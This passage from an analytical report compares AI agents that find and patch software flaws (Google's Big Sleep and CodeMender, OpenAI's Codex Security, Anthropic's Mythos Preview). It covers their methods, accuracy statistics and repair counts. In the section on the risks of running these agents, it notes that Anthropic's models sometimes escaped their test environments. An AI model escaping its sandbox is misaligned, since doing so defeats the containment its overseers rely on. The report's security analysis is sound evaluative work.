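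| Patch flaws automatically | Yes: Boston | Yes: Codex Security | Generally available, as a preview | OpenAI's 2024 review; OpenAI's help page |
| Improve patch management | None found | Partly: Codex Security ranks flaws; Defense Factory reduces backlogs | Generally available, as a preview (Codex Security) | OpenAI's launch post; Le Monde Informatique |
| Improve confidential computing on GPUs | Yes: Mithril Security | None found | None | OpenAI's 2024 review; OpenAI's product list |
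| Create honeypots and other decoys | None found | None found | None | No match in the grant reviews or on OpenAI's product list |
| Help analysts write malware detections | Partly: Socket | Partly: Daybreak | Open to approved users | Socket; OpenAI's Daybreak page |
| Compare security controls with compliance rules | Partly: Coguard | None found | None | OpenAI's 2024 review; OpenAI's product list |
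| Help developers make software secure by design | Partly: secure code generation, no grantee named | Yes: free skill for coding agents | Generally available | OpenAI's 2025 review; *security-best-practices* |
| Help end users adopt good security habits | None found | None found | None | No match in the grant reviews or on OpenAI's product list |
| Help engineers create threat models | None found | Yes: Codex Security; free skill | Generally available (Codex Security as a preview) | OpenAI's launch post; AI Agents Directory |
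| Produce threat intelligence tailored to an organization | None found | None found | None | OpenAI's 2025 review describes such work only inside the company |
| Move code to memory-safe languages | None found | None found | None | No match in the grant reviews or on OpenAI's product list |

Of the 16 ideas, four match a grant, three partly match one, and nine have no match that we found. Four match a tool, five partly match one, and seven have no match that we found. Only two ideas, finding flaws and patching them, clearly match both a grant and a tool. For five ideas, we found no match of either kind, not even a partial one. Some of these judgments are debatable. For instance, OpenAI says that Daybreak can improve "detections" but doesn't say whether it means detections of malware, so a stricter reader would count no tool for malware detection.

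OpenAI's tools mostly deal with code. Six of the 16 ideas concern making or repairing software, and OpenAI has released something for five of them. For the other ten, it offers at most a general product. The 13 skills that OpenAI published for Codex Security also focus on code, covering steps such as discovering a flaw, validating it, fixing it and writing it up. The triage skill sorts suspected flaws in code, not alerts about an attack in progress.

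Even within this cluster, the tools serve developers better than the people who run the software. The 2023 idea for patch management included scheduling and installing updates, but Defense Factory prepares fixes for a team's own code. It would therefore help the maker of a mail program more than a hospital that must decide when it can safely install the new version.

Threat modeling became a product feature, although it had no publicized grant. Codex Security drafts a threat model before it looks for flaws, and the user can correct it. If a scan misses the areas that matter to a team, OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* advises editing the threat model first.

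General models may already do much of the work called for by the ideas that products only partly match. As early as 2024, OpenAI reported that security workers were using ChatGPT to write programs that read activity logs, to analyze evidence during investigations and to summarize incidents under time pressure. OpenAI later offered this kind of help more deliberately, and its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from November 2026, includes investigating suspicious activity among the uses of Daybreak. But forensic investigators still get a capable general model rather than a tool like the one for programmers, which runs the whole search for flaws in code and drafts the repair.

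OpenAI's general tools may also cover some ideas that have no dedicated product. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent the kind of overflow that made the calendar program in the earlier example vulnerable. Moving old code into them would remove many such flaws at once, including ones that nobody has found. OpenAI's product list has no tool for this, but its coding agents can translate programs between languages, so a team could ask them to do it. A general model could presumably also help set up honeypots, which are decoy systems that lure attackers so that defenders can watch or delay them.

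OpenAI pursued some ideas for its own use. In its 2025 review, OpenAI said that it was working with academic, government and commercial experts to collect examples of advanced security reasoning and train its models on them. This is close to the first idea on the list, but was mainly meant to improve OpenAI's own models. It was also using AI agents to detect attacks on itself and give its security staff intelligence. Neither effort counts as a defensive application until outsiders can use the results, although they may have gained access to better-trained models through later products.

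Partner companies may also have filled some of the gaps. By September 2026, security vendors and service firms were offering more than 35 products and services built on Daybreak's models. The table leaves these out because it compares OpenAI's ideas only with OpenAI's own tools.

OpenAI also moved into work that the 2023 call had excluded. The second product of November 12, Daybreak Red Team, sends AI agents to attack a customer's web applications with permission. At first, only selected customers could use it, and others had to join a waiting list. A week earlier, in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI had introduced a specialized model trained to find flaws that an attacker could really exploit and to stay within the limits a researcher sets. These tools can serve defenders well, but offensive and defensive projects had become much harder to tell apart than the original rules implied.

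None of this shows that the grants led to the products. Boston University received support for finding and fixing flaws with language models, and OpenAI later released a tool that does both, but many security researchers were pursuing the same goal. The application form also requires applicants to accept that OpenAI may independently develop projects similar or identical to theirs. This looks like routine legal protection, but it makes a resemblance between a proposal and a later product weak evidence that one led to the other. The 2025 review suggests that the products grew out of OpenAI's own work. By then OpenAI was training its own models to find and patch flaws, had already found some in open-source software, and said that it intended to lead the industry in code security. Seven months later it announced Aardvark, the agent that became Codex Security.

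## How do the vulnerability-finding agents work, and what have they found?

Big Sleep, Codex Security and Claude Security all use a language model to read code and look for flaws, much as a human researcher would. Security teams already had a powerful automatic method, fuzzing, which feeds a program random or malformed input until it fails. The agents are most useful when they find flaws that fuzzing misses.

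### Fuzzing and its blind spots

A fuzzer for the calendar program described earlier would start with a few valid invitations and change them at random, for example by adding characters or deleting a line. It would run the program on thousands of these variants and save any that caused a crash. Many fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches, and make further changes to inputs that reach new code. The fuzzer would probably produce an overlong title quickly, and the maintainer would get the exact invitation that caused the crash. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, think this precision is a significant reason fuzzing became much more popular than static analysis, which examines code without running it.

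But suppose the program skips its length check only for invitations that contain a particular 12-character code, left over from an old calendar product. Random changes would almost never produce that code, while anyone who reads the program can see it.

Fuzzers also tend to miss flaws that don't cause a crash, because the program keeps running normally and an ordinary fuzzer has nothing to record. OpenAI lists several such flaws among Codex Security's discoveries. One was a way to bypass two-factor authentication, the second step of a login, in a program called Gogs. With another, changing a user's password did not replace the existing login session.

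Google's Chrome security team writes in *Stronger with every update* (2026) that fuzzing remains especially effective for flaws that arise when distant parts of the code interact, or that require a combination of seemingly unrelated operations. A human or model reading the code may never consider those parts together. The team uses both fuzzing and AI.

### Google's Naptime and Big Sleep

In mid-2023, Project Zero began working on a method for finding vulnerabilities with language models, which it published in June 2024 as Project Naptime. The name was a joke about researchers napping while the software did their jobs.

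A Naptime agent has four tools. A code browser lets it look up any function and find every place that uses it. A Python tool lets it run short programs to do exact calculations and build precise test inputs. A debugger runs the target program on those inputs and lets the agent pause it to inspect its state. The agent reports success with the fourth tool, and a separate controller then checks whether the program really crashed. This check confirms the crash, but the agent can still be wrong about the cause.

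Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's collection of small artificial programs with planted flaws. Under Meta's rules, a model saw the source code and had to answer without writing out any reasoning or running anything. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on buffer overflows, the type of flaw in the calendar program. With Naptime and 20 attempts, it scored 1.00. The extra attempts explain only a small part of this improvement, since GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 with 20 attempts under Meta's rules but 0.71 with a single attempt in Naptime.

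Naptime helped less with more complicated memory flaws. GPT-4 Turbo's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.42 to 0.76, but some of the test programs contained an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended. When the researchers removed it, the scores were 0.32 without Naptime and 0.55 with it. Glazunov and Brand concluded that such tools needed to improve substantially before they could make a meaningful difference to researchers' daily work. They also pointed out that the test programs always contained a flaw, whereas much of the work on real software is deciding where to look.

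Naptime became Big Sleep when Google DeepMind joined the project. The team then made the search more manageable by looking for variants of known flaws. After a maintainer fixes a mistake in one place, the same mistake may remain elsewhere in the program, and attackers have repeatedly exploited such remaining flaws. An agent that starts from a past fix has a specific theory to test. For example, if the calendar maintainer had just fixed the code that copies an event's title, the agent would check the code that copies its location for the same mistake.

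For its first large trial on real software, the team collected recent changes to SQLite, removed the trivial ones by hand and asked the agent to look for related problems that might remain. In early October 2024, the agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found one. SQLite sometimes stores −1 as a special marker in place of a column number. One function did not handle this marker and could write just outside the memory set aside for it.

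The agent was investigating a different suspected flaw when it found this one. It tried to adapt one of SQLite's own tests, which failed because a component was missing. It then looked for a substitute and wrote a new test, which crashed the program in a place only loosely related to the change it had started from. It accurately explained the cause of the crash. According to Google Project Zero, the SQLite developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report. The faulty code had not yet appeared in an official release, so users were never exposed.

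Google believed Big Sleep's discovery of a flaw in SQLite was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. Google limited the claim to memory-safety flaws because other AI tools had already found other types, according to ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*. Google had chosen SQLite because Team Atlanta, a competitor in DARPA's AI security contest, had found a less serious flaw there earlier that year.

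The discovery is limited evidence against fuzzing. Fuzzers had missed the flaw partly because one setup left out the affected component and another contained an older version of the function without the mistake. The Big Sleep team then fuzzed a suitable version for 150 CPU-hours, only about six days on a single processor core, and still didn't find the flaw. But the team conceded that its fuzzer was poorly suited to SQLite's text commands. It thought that a fuzzer designed for the target program would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep was at the time.

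### The SQLite flaw that attackers reportedly knew about

In July 2025, Google made a much stronger claim about CVE-2025-6965, the SQLite flaw that Google Cloud described as known only to attackers. In The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson said the company's threat intelligence group had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but couldn't tell which flaw they had. The group passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw.

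This account is plausible, and it explains how Google could have known about a planned attack before it knew the flaw. It also gives Big Sleep a smaller role than "AI stops attack" might suggest, since people found the clues that started the search. Public records confirm that the flaw existed, but not that it was the one the attackers had. The attackers might have been preparing to use a different flaw in the same program, and outsiders can't rule this out because Google declined to tell The Record who the attackers were or what the clues were.

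Google also called the flaw critical. Particle.news' *Google Publishes First 20 Vulnerabilities Found by Big Sleep AI* gives its severity as 7.2 out of 10, which is high on the standard scale, one level below critical.

### Big Sleep's totals and access

Google later published a first list of 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software. Some were in the video and audio software FFmpeg and the image converter ImageMagick, according to Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*. Google gave all 20 the same second-level priority for repair, although their possible impact ranged from low to high, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*. Google initially withheld the details, as is usual in coordinated disclosure. Particle.news reports that Big Sleep found and reproduced the flaws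 by itself, and that human experts checked the reports.

The list of 20 appears to be the latest public count for Big Sleep alone. By July 2026, Big Sleep and CodeMender were checking all new changes to Chrome's code every day. Google says that in May 2026 the two together stopped more than 20 flaws, including a critical one, before they reached users.

Chrome's security team built another search agent in early 2026. It found a flaw more than 13 years old that could have let an attacker who already controlled one part of the browser read files on the user's computer. The team has since given the agent a record of Chrome's past flaws and code changes, and added a "critic" agent that works separately from it. The team also runs the search several times on the same code, because a model can miss a flaw on one run and find it on the next.

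Chrome's security fixes surged in 2026, passing 1,000 in two versions of the browser, but the surge can't be attributed to Big Sleep. SecurityWeek found it unclear which model had discovered the flaws. Chrome's newer agent can run models from several developers, and Google was also among the organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

Google runs Big Sleep on its own software and on open-source projects, but doesn't appear to offer it to outsiders. Open-source maintainers can benefit when Google reports a flaw the agent found, but they have no evident way to request a scan. Google does sell CodeMender to customers.

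### From Aardvark to Codex Security

OpenAI designed its agent, Aardvark, to follow a software project from day to day. The company used it for several months on its own code and with a few partners before opening the private beta in October 2025. At that time, Aardvark ran on GPT-5.

Aardvark first reads a project's whole repository (its code and change history) and writes a threat model. For the calendar program, the threat model might record that invitations come from strangers and that the program runs inside people's mail software.

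Aardvark then scans each commit, or saved change, against the threat model and the rest of the code. If a programmer adds support for event locations, for example, it looks at how the new lines handle text from an invitation. When a customer first connects a project, Aardvark also scans the project's history for older flaws.

Aardvark tries to trigger suspected flaws in an isolated environment. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then drafts a patch, which Aardvark scans before a person reviews it. Aardvark reads code and also writes and runs tests, but OpenAI says it doesn't rely on fuzzing.

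In OpenAI's tests, Aardvark found 92 percent of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of repositories. This figure measures recall but not precision, which is the share of a tool's reports that are correct. A scanner could reach perfect recall by flagging every line of code, but its reports would be useless. OpenAI also selected the repositories, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

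OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security and released it as a research preview on March 6, 2026, with the first month free. Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026) describes it as an entry into a growing market in which OpenAI competes with security vendors and other AI laboratories.

In the 30 days before the release, the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits for beta customers and reported 792 critical findings (about one per 1,500 commits) and 10,561 high-severity findings (about one per 114). OpenAI presented the low rate of critical findings as a sign that the agent doesn't overwhelm reviewers, which may be true, but it didn't say how many of the findings people had confirmed.

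The evidence is stronger for a much smaller number of flaws, because they have public CVE entries that let other researchers examine the claims. By the March release, OpenAI's reports to open-source projects had led to 14 such entries, up from ten in October. Someone else had also reported two of the 14 flaws. The affected software included GnuTLS, which encrypts internet connections.

OpenAI also reported that the agent had become more precise during the beta. In one case, noise fell by 84 percent over repeated scans of the same code. Across all repositories, findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90 percent. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates for these figures or for the halving of false positives mentioned earlier.

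OpenAI says the cloud version had scanned more than 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases by June 2026.

### Who can use Codex Security, and at what price

OpenAI now offers Codex Security in several forms. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* describes a cloud service that continuously watches a repository, a reviewer for proposed changes on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a plugin that scans a whole project or a single component. The plugin can also work through a backlog of alerts from other scanners and check which ones matter. On September 30, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits* that OpenAI had expanded the cloud service's continuous review.

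Programmers can also run scans from a command line. OpenAI published the code for the command-line tool in July 2026, but this code only sends work to the scanner and receives the results. The scanner itself remained available only to approved customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*).

By October 2026, OpenAI listed customers on its ChatGPT Pro, Enterprise, Edu and Business plans as eligible for the research preview. However, OpenAI says in its developer documentation that it manages access, and it tells customers who lack access to contact their account team. Some customers on an eligible plan may therefore need help from OpenAI before they can scan anything.

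OpenAI charges for the cloud version by the token, so larger projects cost more to scan. Existing customers must agree before OpenAI starts charging them, and scanning pauses if their funds run out. The cheapest ChatGPT Pro plan cost $100 a month in spring 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*. A volunteer maintainer might find that expensive, although OpenAI gives free accounts to some open-source projects.

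### Anthropic's scanning method

Anthropic launched Claude Code Security in February 2026, a month before OpenAI launched Codex Security, according to *OpenAI Launches Codex Security to Find, Patch Code Vulnerabilities* (Curry, 2026). By May, Anthropic had a scanner called Claude Security in public beta for Enterprise customers.

In May, Anthropic also began offering qualifying security teams the tools that it and its Glasswing partners had used with Mythos Preview. These include a harness, the software around a model that organizes its work. With the harness, Claude first maps the codebase. A threat-model builder identifies the parts an attacker would most likely target, so that Claude can look there first. Claude then scans the code with several subagents, which are separate runs of the model. Splitting the work presumably helps with large projects, since a single run can't pay close attention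 to millions of lines at once. Finally, Claude checks and ranks the findings and writes reports.

During triage, Claude should catch false positives, such as the harmless line in the calendar example, by reading the surrounding code. Claude also merges reports with the same underlying cause, so the maintainer doesn't receive ten reports about one mistake.

According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Claude Security rechecks every finding in a separate pass. When Claude prepares a patch, it looks for the same flaw elsewhere in the code, much like Big Sleep's search for variants. It also writes a test that programmers can use to check that the flaw hasn't returned. Anthropic has published versions of its detection agent and its instructions for triage and patching, so a team without Claude Security can build something similar.

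### The Firefox results

The best-known result of Anthropic's work came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla first used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic credits with finding more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. It then tested Mythos Preview, and found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, released in April 2026. Anthropic says this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, and says elsewhere that it was more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average.

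People at Mozilla decided which of Claude's findings to patch. This is a fairly strong check, because Firefox's developers know the code and have no reason to spend time on imaginary flaws. But the total of 271 counts only the flaws Mozilla fixed. It doesn't show how many reports Mozilla rejected, so it can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate. It also doesn't show how many of the 271 an attacker could realistically have used.

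Mythos Preview probably caused much of the increase, since it also far outperformed earlier models elsewhere. But Mozilla had more experience with Claude by then and may have scanned more code. A fair comparison would test both models on the same version of Firefox with the same budget.

### Outside checks on Mythos Preview

Anthropic's scans of open-source software offer better evidence of accuracy. By May 22, 2026, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 projects, found 23,019 possible flaws, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had carefully checked 1,752 of the 6,202.

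The reviewers judged 1,587 of these (90.6 percent) to be real, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4 percent) as high or critical severity. Of the rest, 165 were false positives and 493 described real flaws that the model had rated too severely. Exaggerated ratings cause less trouble than false positives, but they could still lead a maintainer to fix the wrong problem first.

Anthropic used these rates to estimate that its existing reports contained nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. The estimate is reasonable if the 1,752 checked reports were typical of the rest, but too high if reviewers started with the most convincing ones. The firms were also working with Anthropic on the project, though their review is much better than having the model check its own reports.

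One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The flaw could have let an attacker forge the certificate that browsers and other programs use to confirm a website's identity, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site. wolfSSL was known for its security, so finding a flaw there is more impressive than finding one in neglected code.

Glasswing partners have made their own assessments. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. XBOW, an independent security company, praised the model's precision. Anthropic's account of these two assessments includes no rates that others could compare.

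Anthropic says Mythos 5.2, a new version of one of its strongest models, is better at finding flaws than the previous version (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, November 2026).

### Method, proof and price compared

The three companies' methods have become more alike. All three can examine new code as programmers write it, and all use some second step to remove false positives. They still differ in the checks a finding must pass before anyone sees it.

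| | Google: Big Sleep | OpenAI: Codex Security | Anthropic: Claude Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it searches | Looks for variants of past flaws; also checks new changes to Chrome | Writes a threat model, then scans the project's history and each new change | Reads the code for flaws that an attacker could reach and use |
| Proof before reporting | Reproduces the flaw; human experts reportedly check the report | Tries to reproduce the flaw where practical | Checks each finding again in a separate pass |
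| Price | Not on sale | Charges by the token; the cheapest eligible individual plan cost $100 a month in spring 2026 | No separate price on Anthropic's cyber defense page |
| Stage in late 2026 | In use at Google; closed to outsiders | Research preview on eligible ChatGPT plans | Public beta for business customers, as of August |

A crash is the strictest proof of the three, because a computer can check it without judgment. Glazunov and Brand built Naptime around this idea. But an agent that must produce a crash will overlook flaws like the bypassed login in Gogs, where nothing crashes. An agent that checks its findings by rereading the code can report such flaws, but it may also repeat its original mistake. That risk is probably why Anthropic usually has people reproduce a flaw in open-source software before reporting it. By May 2026, though, Anthropic had also sent maintainers 1,129 unchecked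 reports at their request.

Codex Security falls between the two. It tries to reproduce each likely flaw but sometimes fails because some programs are hard to run in isolation. Customers can make reproduction more likely by setting up an environment that matches their own system. When it prepares a fix, it tries to write a test that fails before the patch and passes afterward. If it can't do so safely, it records what remains unproven, according to OpenAI.

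Running the agents also creates some risk, because a program that can find and test flaws could do damage outside its test environment. Chrome's team runs its scans on locked-down machines without general internet access. Codex Security's command-line version runs with the user's permissions and doesn't pause for approval, so OpenAI advises users to remove unrelated passwords and keys first. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was less likely than earlier versions to escape its test environment, which implies that they sometimes did.

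### Independent tests of accuracy

No published test seems to compare all three agents on the same code. The closest is a test of Codex Security against two established scanners, Snyk and Semgrep, on one codebase. The blog article *Codex Security CLI* relays the results and describes the test as independent.

| Scanner | Findings | Confirmed as real | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Security | 31 | 23 | 74% |
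| Snyk | 89 | 25 | 28% |
| Semgrep | 147 | 29 | 20% |

Codex Security was much more precise, raising eight false alarms compared with 64 from Snyk and 118 from Semgrep. But Semgrep found six more real flaws, so a team that replaced it with Codex Security might have missed some. OpenAI recommends keeping existing scanners. The results are also second-hand, and they cover only one codebase, so they don't establish how the tools compare on other software.

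The agents shouldn't be ranked by their headline percentages, because these measure different things. Aardvark's 92 percent is recall, the share of flaws already known to OpenAI that it found. Mythos Preview's 90.6 percent is precision, the share of its most serious reports that were correct. Codex Security's 74 percent is also precision, but on different code and with different reviewers. Big Sleep has no comparable figure, since its list of 20 confirmed flaws doesn't include the number of failed attempts.

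Recall, the share of a program's flaws that an agent finds, is the hardest thing to measure on real software because nobody knows how many flaws a program contains. Repeated scans can give a rough idea of it, because they can find flaws that a single scan misses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws in far more projects with 30 attempts than with one, and Chrome's team rescans its code for a similar reason. Passing a single scan is therefore only weak evidence that a project is free of flaws.

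## How many of the flaws were repaired?

Finding a flaw with an AI agent does not make users safer until someone repairs it, and repairs have fallen far behind discoveries. According to its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers by November 2. As far as the company knew, maintainers had patched 629 of them. Anthropic also had more than 25,000 possible flaws that neither its reviewers nor any maintainer had yet seen. AI can now write many of the patches, but people still have to decide which reports deserve attention, review the patches and release new versions.

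### CodeMender, from crash to patch

CodeMender, Google DeepMind's repair agent, begins by looking for the cause of a flaw, which may be far from the place where the program crashes. In an example Google DeepMind gave when it introduced the agent in October 2025, a crash report pointed to a buffer overflow like the one in the calendar program, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of its place while reading a file in XML, a common format for structured data. A patch at the point of the crash could have hidden the symptom without fixing the mistake. CodeMender traces causes with a debugger and a tool for browsing the code, much as Big Sleep does.

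The agent then writes a patch and tests it with several kinds of program analysis. It can examine the new code without running it, watch it run, or fuzz it. It can also give the old and new versions the same input and compare the results, which should match except where the flaw was. It sometimes uses a solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. In the calendar program, a solver could check whether any title that is too long could still get past the new length check.

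A second model compares the original code with the patched code to check whether the patch broke anything. If it finds a problem, CodeMender revises the patch. Two similar models may miss the same mistake, so passing this check is weaker evidence than passing a test that runs the code. When Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, human researchers reviewed every patch before it went to an open-source project, and the project's maintainers could reject it.

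Open-source projects accepted 72 of CodeMender's fixes in its first six months. Some of these projects had as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Google DeepMind didn't say how many patches its reviewers or the maintainers had rejected, so the figures don't give a success rate.

CodeMender can also make code safer before anyone has found a specific flaw in it. Google DeepMind used it to add annotations to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library. The annotations make the compiler add checks that stop the program if it tries to write past the end of a block of memory, an error called an overflow. An attacker might still use an overflow to crash the program, but not to take it over. In 2023, attackers used an overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owners doing anything. According to Google DeepMind, the annotations would have prevented attackers from exploiting that flaw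 and most other overflows in the same parts of the library. This kind of hardening deals with many flaws without a separate report for each, but maintainers have to accept a larger change to their code.

*From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced that Google had connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz has reported tens of thousands of bugs since 2016, but maintainers have had to write the fixes. Now the service passes crash details to CodeMender, which explores several possible causes in parallel and drafts a patch. The system then checks that the patched program compiles, that the crash is gone and that the program still passes its other tests.

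Because the process starts from a reproducible crash, maintainers should see very few false positives. It will miss flaws that don't cause crashes, and so far it covers only memory-safety flaws in C and C++ programs. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-written patches have taken more of maintainers' time than they saved. Google therefore sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code, and its engineers review each patch during the beta. The announcement gives no count of patches that maintainers have accepted through the service.

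A company that buys CodeMender from Google Cloud for its own code can approve a patch itself, without waiting for an outside volunteer.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA tested automated repair under controlled conditions in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams reached the final with systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI provided technical advice, and each gave the finalists $350,000 in credits.

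The organizers planted 70 flaws in real open-source programs. According to DARPA, the teams together found 54 of them (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent), or about four in five of those they found. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers hadn't planted, and supplied patches for 11. Each task, an assignment to examine a program or a recent change to one, cost about $152 on average. A task could turn up several flaws or none, so this figure isn't the cost per patch.

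These results make patching look fairly easy partly because of the conditions. The totals combine seven systems, and any one of them would have patched fewer flaws. A patch counted as soon as it passed the organizers' tests, so no team had to persuade a busy volunteer maintainer to read a report, accept a stranger's code and publish a new version.

### From 6,202 findings to 75 patches

Findings from Anthropic's scan of open-source software had to go through the software's maintainers. By May 22, 2026, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 findings as high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 28 percent of these and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical.

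Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers by then. Maintainers had patched 75 of those, or 14 percent. The 75 patches equal 1.2 percent of the original 6,202 findings, but that comparison is too harsh because the model had rated many of the findings too severely, and some were wrong. The patches still equal only about 2 percent of the nearly 3,900 real flaws that Anthropic estimated at that severity.

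The 530 reported flaws include 175 that are not among the 1,094 that reviewers confirmed. These were sent unchecked to maintainers who had asked for such reports, and only Claude had rated their severity. If Claude was right about them as often as it was about the findings that reviewers assessed, around 65 of the 175 were either less serious than it had rated them or not real.

The estimate of 3,900 would be too high if the firms began with the most convincing findings, such as those that cause an obvious crash. It could be too low if they began with the most important projects, because other researchers had already examined that code closely and neglected projects might contain more real flaws.

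Later results give some reason to trust the early rate of real findings. Across all severities, the firms had judged 1,726 of 1,900 findings (91 percent) to be real by May and 6,009 of 6,376 by November. Of the findings they reviewed after May, they judged about 96 percent to be real. The rate would probably have fallen if the firms had reviewed the most convincing findings first. But Anthropic was also using newer models by then, and it still chose which findings to send for review.

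The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* gives the May totals for findings of every severity. The table lists them beside the November totals from Anthropic's dashboard.

| Step | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude found possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Outside firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Firms judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
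| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The reported totals include flaws that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without an outside check. These account for 1,129 of the May total and 3,225 of the November total. By November, maintainers had patched a larger share of the reported flaws, but the number without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

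### Why one count is 217 and the other 629

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity compared Anthropic's 37,966 findings with 217 fixes and called the result "a staggering failure." VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and can gain customers by drawing attention to a famous project's shortcomings. But Garrity took the 217 from Anthropic's public ledger, so anyone can repeat his count.

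Anthropic's figure of 629 comes from its dashboard. Anthropic published both this figure and VulnCheck's in the same update on November 2, so three more weeks of patching cannot explain the difference. The 629 could look like a later count because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) repeated it on November 30.

The figures measure different things, and VulnCheck also keeps a wider count of its own.

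| Count | Who keeps it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 217 fixes | Anthropic, in its ledger | Individual entries that the ledger labels as fixed |
| 629 patches | Anthropic, on its dashboard | Reported flaws for which a project has since released a fix, even if nobody replied to the report or published an advisory |
| 733 identifiers | Anthropic, on its dashboard | 230 CVE entries and 503 advisories on GitHub; one flaw can have both, and some may have no patch yet |
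| 442 CVEs | VulnCheck | Catalog entries that it can trace to Anthropic through public records, including changes to the Linux kernel |

VulnCheck's comparison with 37,966 findings is also misleading. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that total includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, counted before anyone checked them. Maintainers couldn't have fixed most of these because they had never heard of them. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic reported, 217 fixes would be 4 percent and 629 would be 12 percent.

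*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's full breakdown of the ledger's 7,349 entries. Besides the 217 fixes, there were 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported, 193 that it had not reported, 1,654 duplicates, and 419 entries that it had withdrawn.

A publication delay may explain part of the gap between the ledger and the dashboard, but it can't explain all of it. Anthropic's policy at the time was to wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, so a patch from October might not appear in the ledger. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard had 421 patches and the ledger had 202 fixes. Those 421 patches were all made by August 26, more than 45 days before the November update, yet the ledger gained only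 15 fixes between September and that update.

VulnCheck's count of 442 CVEs also suggests that the ledger is missing repairs. A CVE entry doesn't prove that a patch exists, but projects often publish the two together, so 629 is probably closer to the real number of patches. The ledger's advantage is that outsiders can inspect its published entries one by one. Anthropic hasn't explained why the ledger's total differs so much from 629.

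The apparent trend also depends on the count. By VulnCheck's count, repairs almost stopped in the fall, with 15 new fixes in about two months. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched 324 flaws between late May and late August, and 208 more by November 2. That is a little over three a day in both periods, so the pace held steady even though Anthropic was reporting many more flaws.

VulnCheck also questioned Anthropic's count of 94.2 percent of reviewed findings as real, asking how that rate could rise while duplicates and withdrawals increased. Anthropic's definitions partly explain this. Anthropic counts a duplicate as a correct finding because it describes a real flaw. It also counts flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, perhaps because attackers can't normally reach the code. A withdrawal can mean that a finding was wrong, or that Anthropic edited the entry and gave it a new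 hash. The rate can therefore be accurate by Anthropic's definition and still overstate how many separate, useful reports maintainers receive.

Severity ratings are a more serious problem for Anthropic's early claims. Garrity found that, among the published flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. This gap is larger than the security firms' reviews suggested in May, and maintainers usually know best how people use their software. However, the published flaws may not be typical, and maintainers might sometimes play down flaws in their own work.

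### Anthropic's three explanations

Anthropic gave three reasons why only 75 serious flaws had patches by May: many reports were still early in the 90-day disclosure window, some projects fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had too much work.

The disclosure window was a reasonable explanation in May, but it explained much less by November, when all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22 were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for these flaws, maintainers would have patched only 39 percent of them. Any early reports that turned out to be duplicates would raise that share, but some of the patches must have been for the thousands of flaws that Anthropic reported later, which would lower it.

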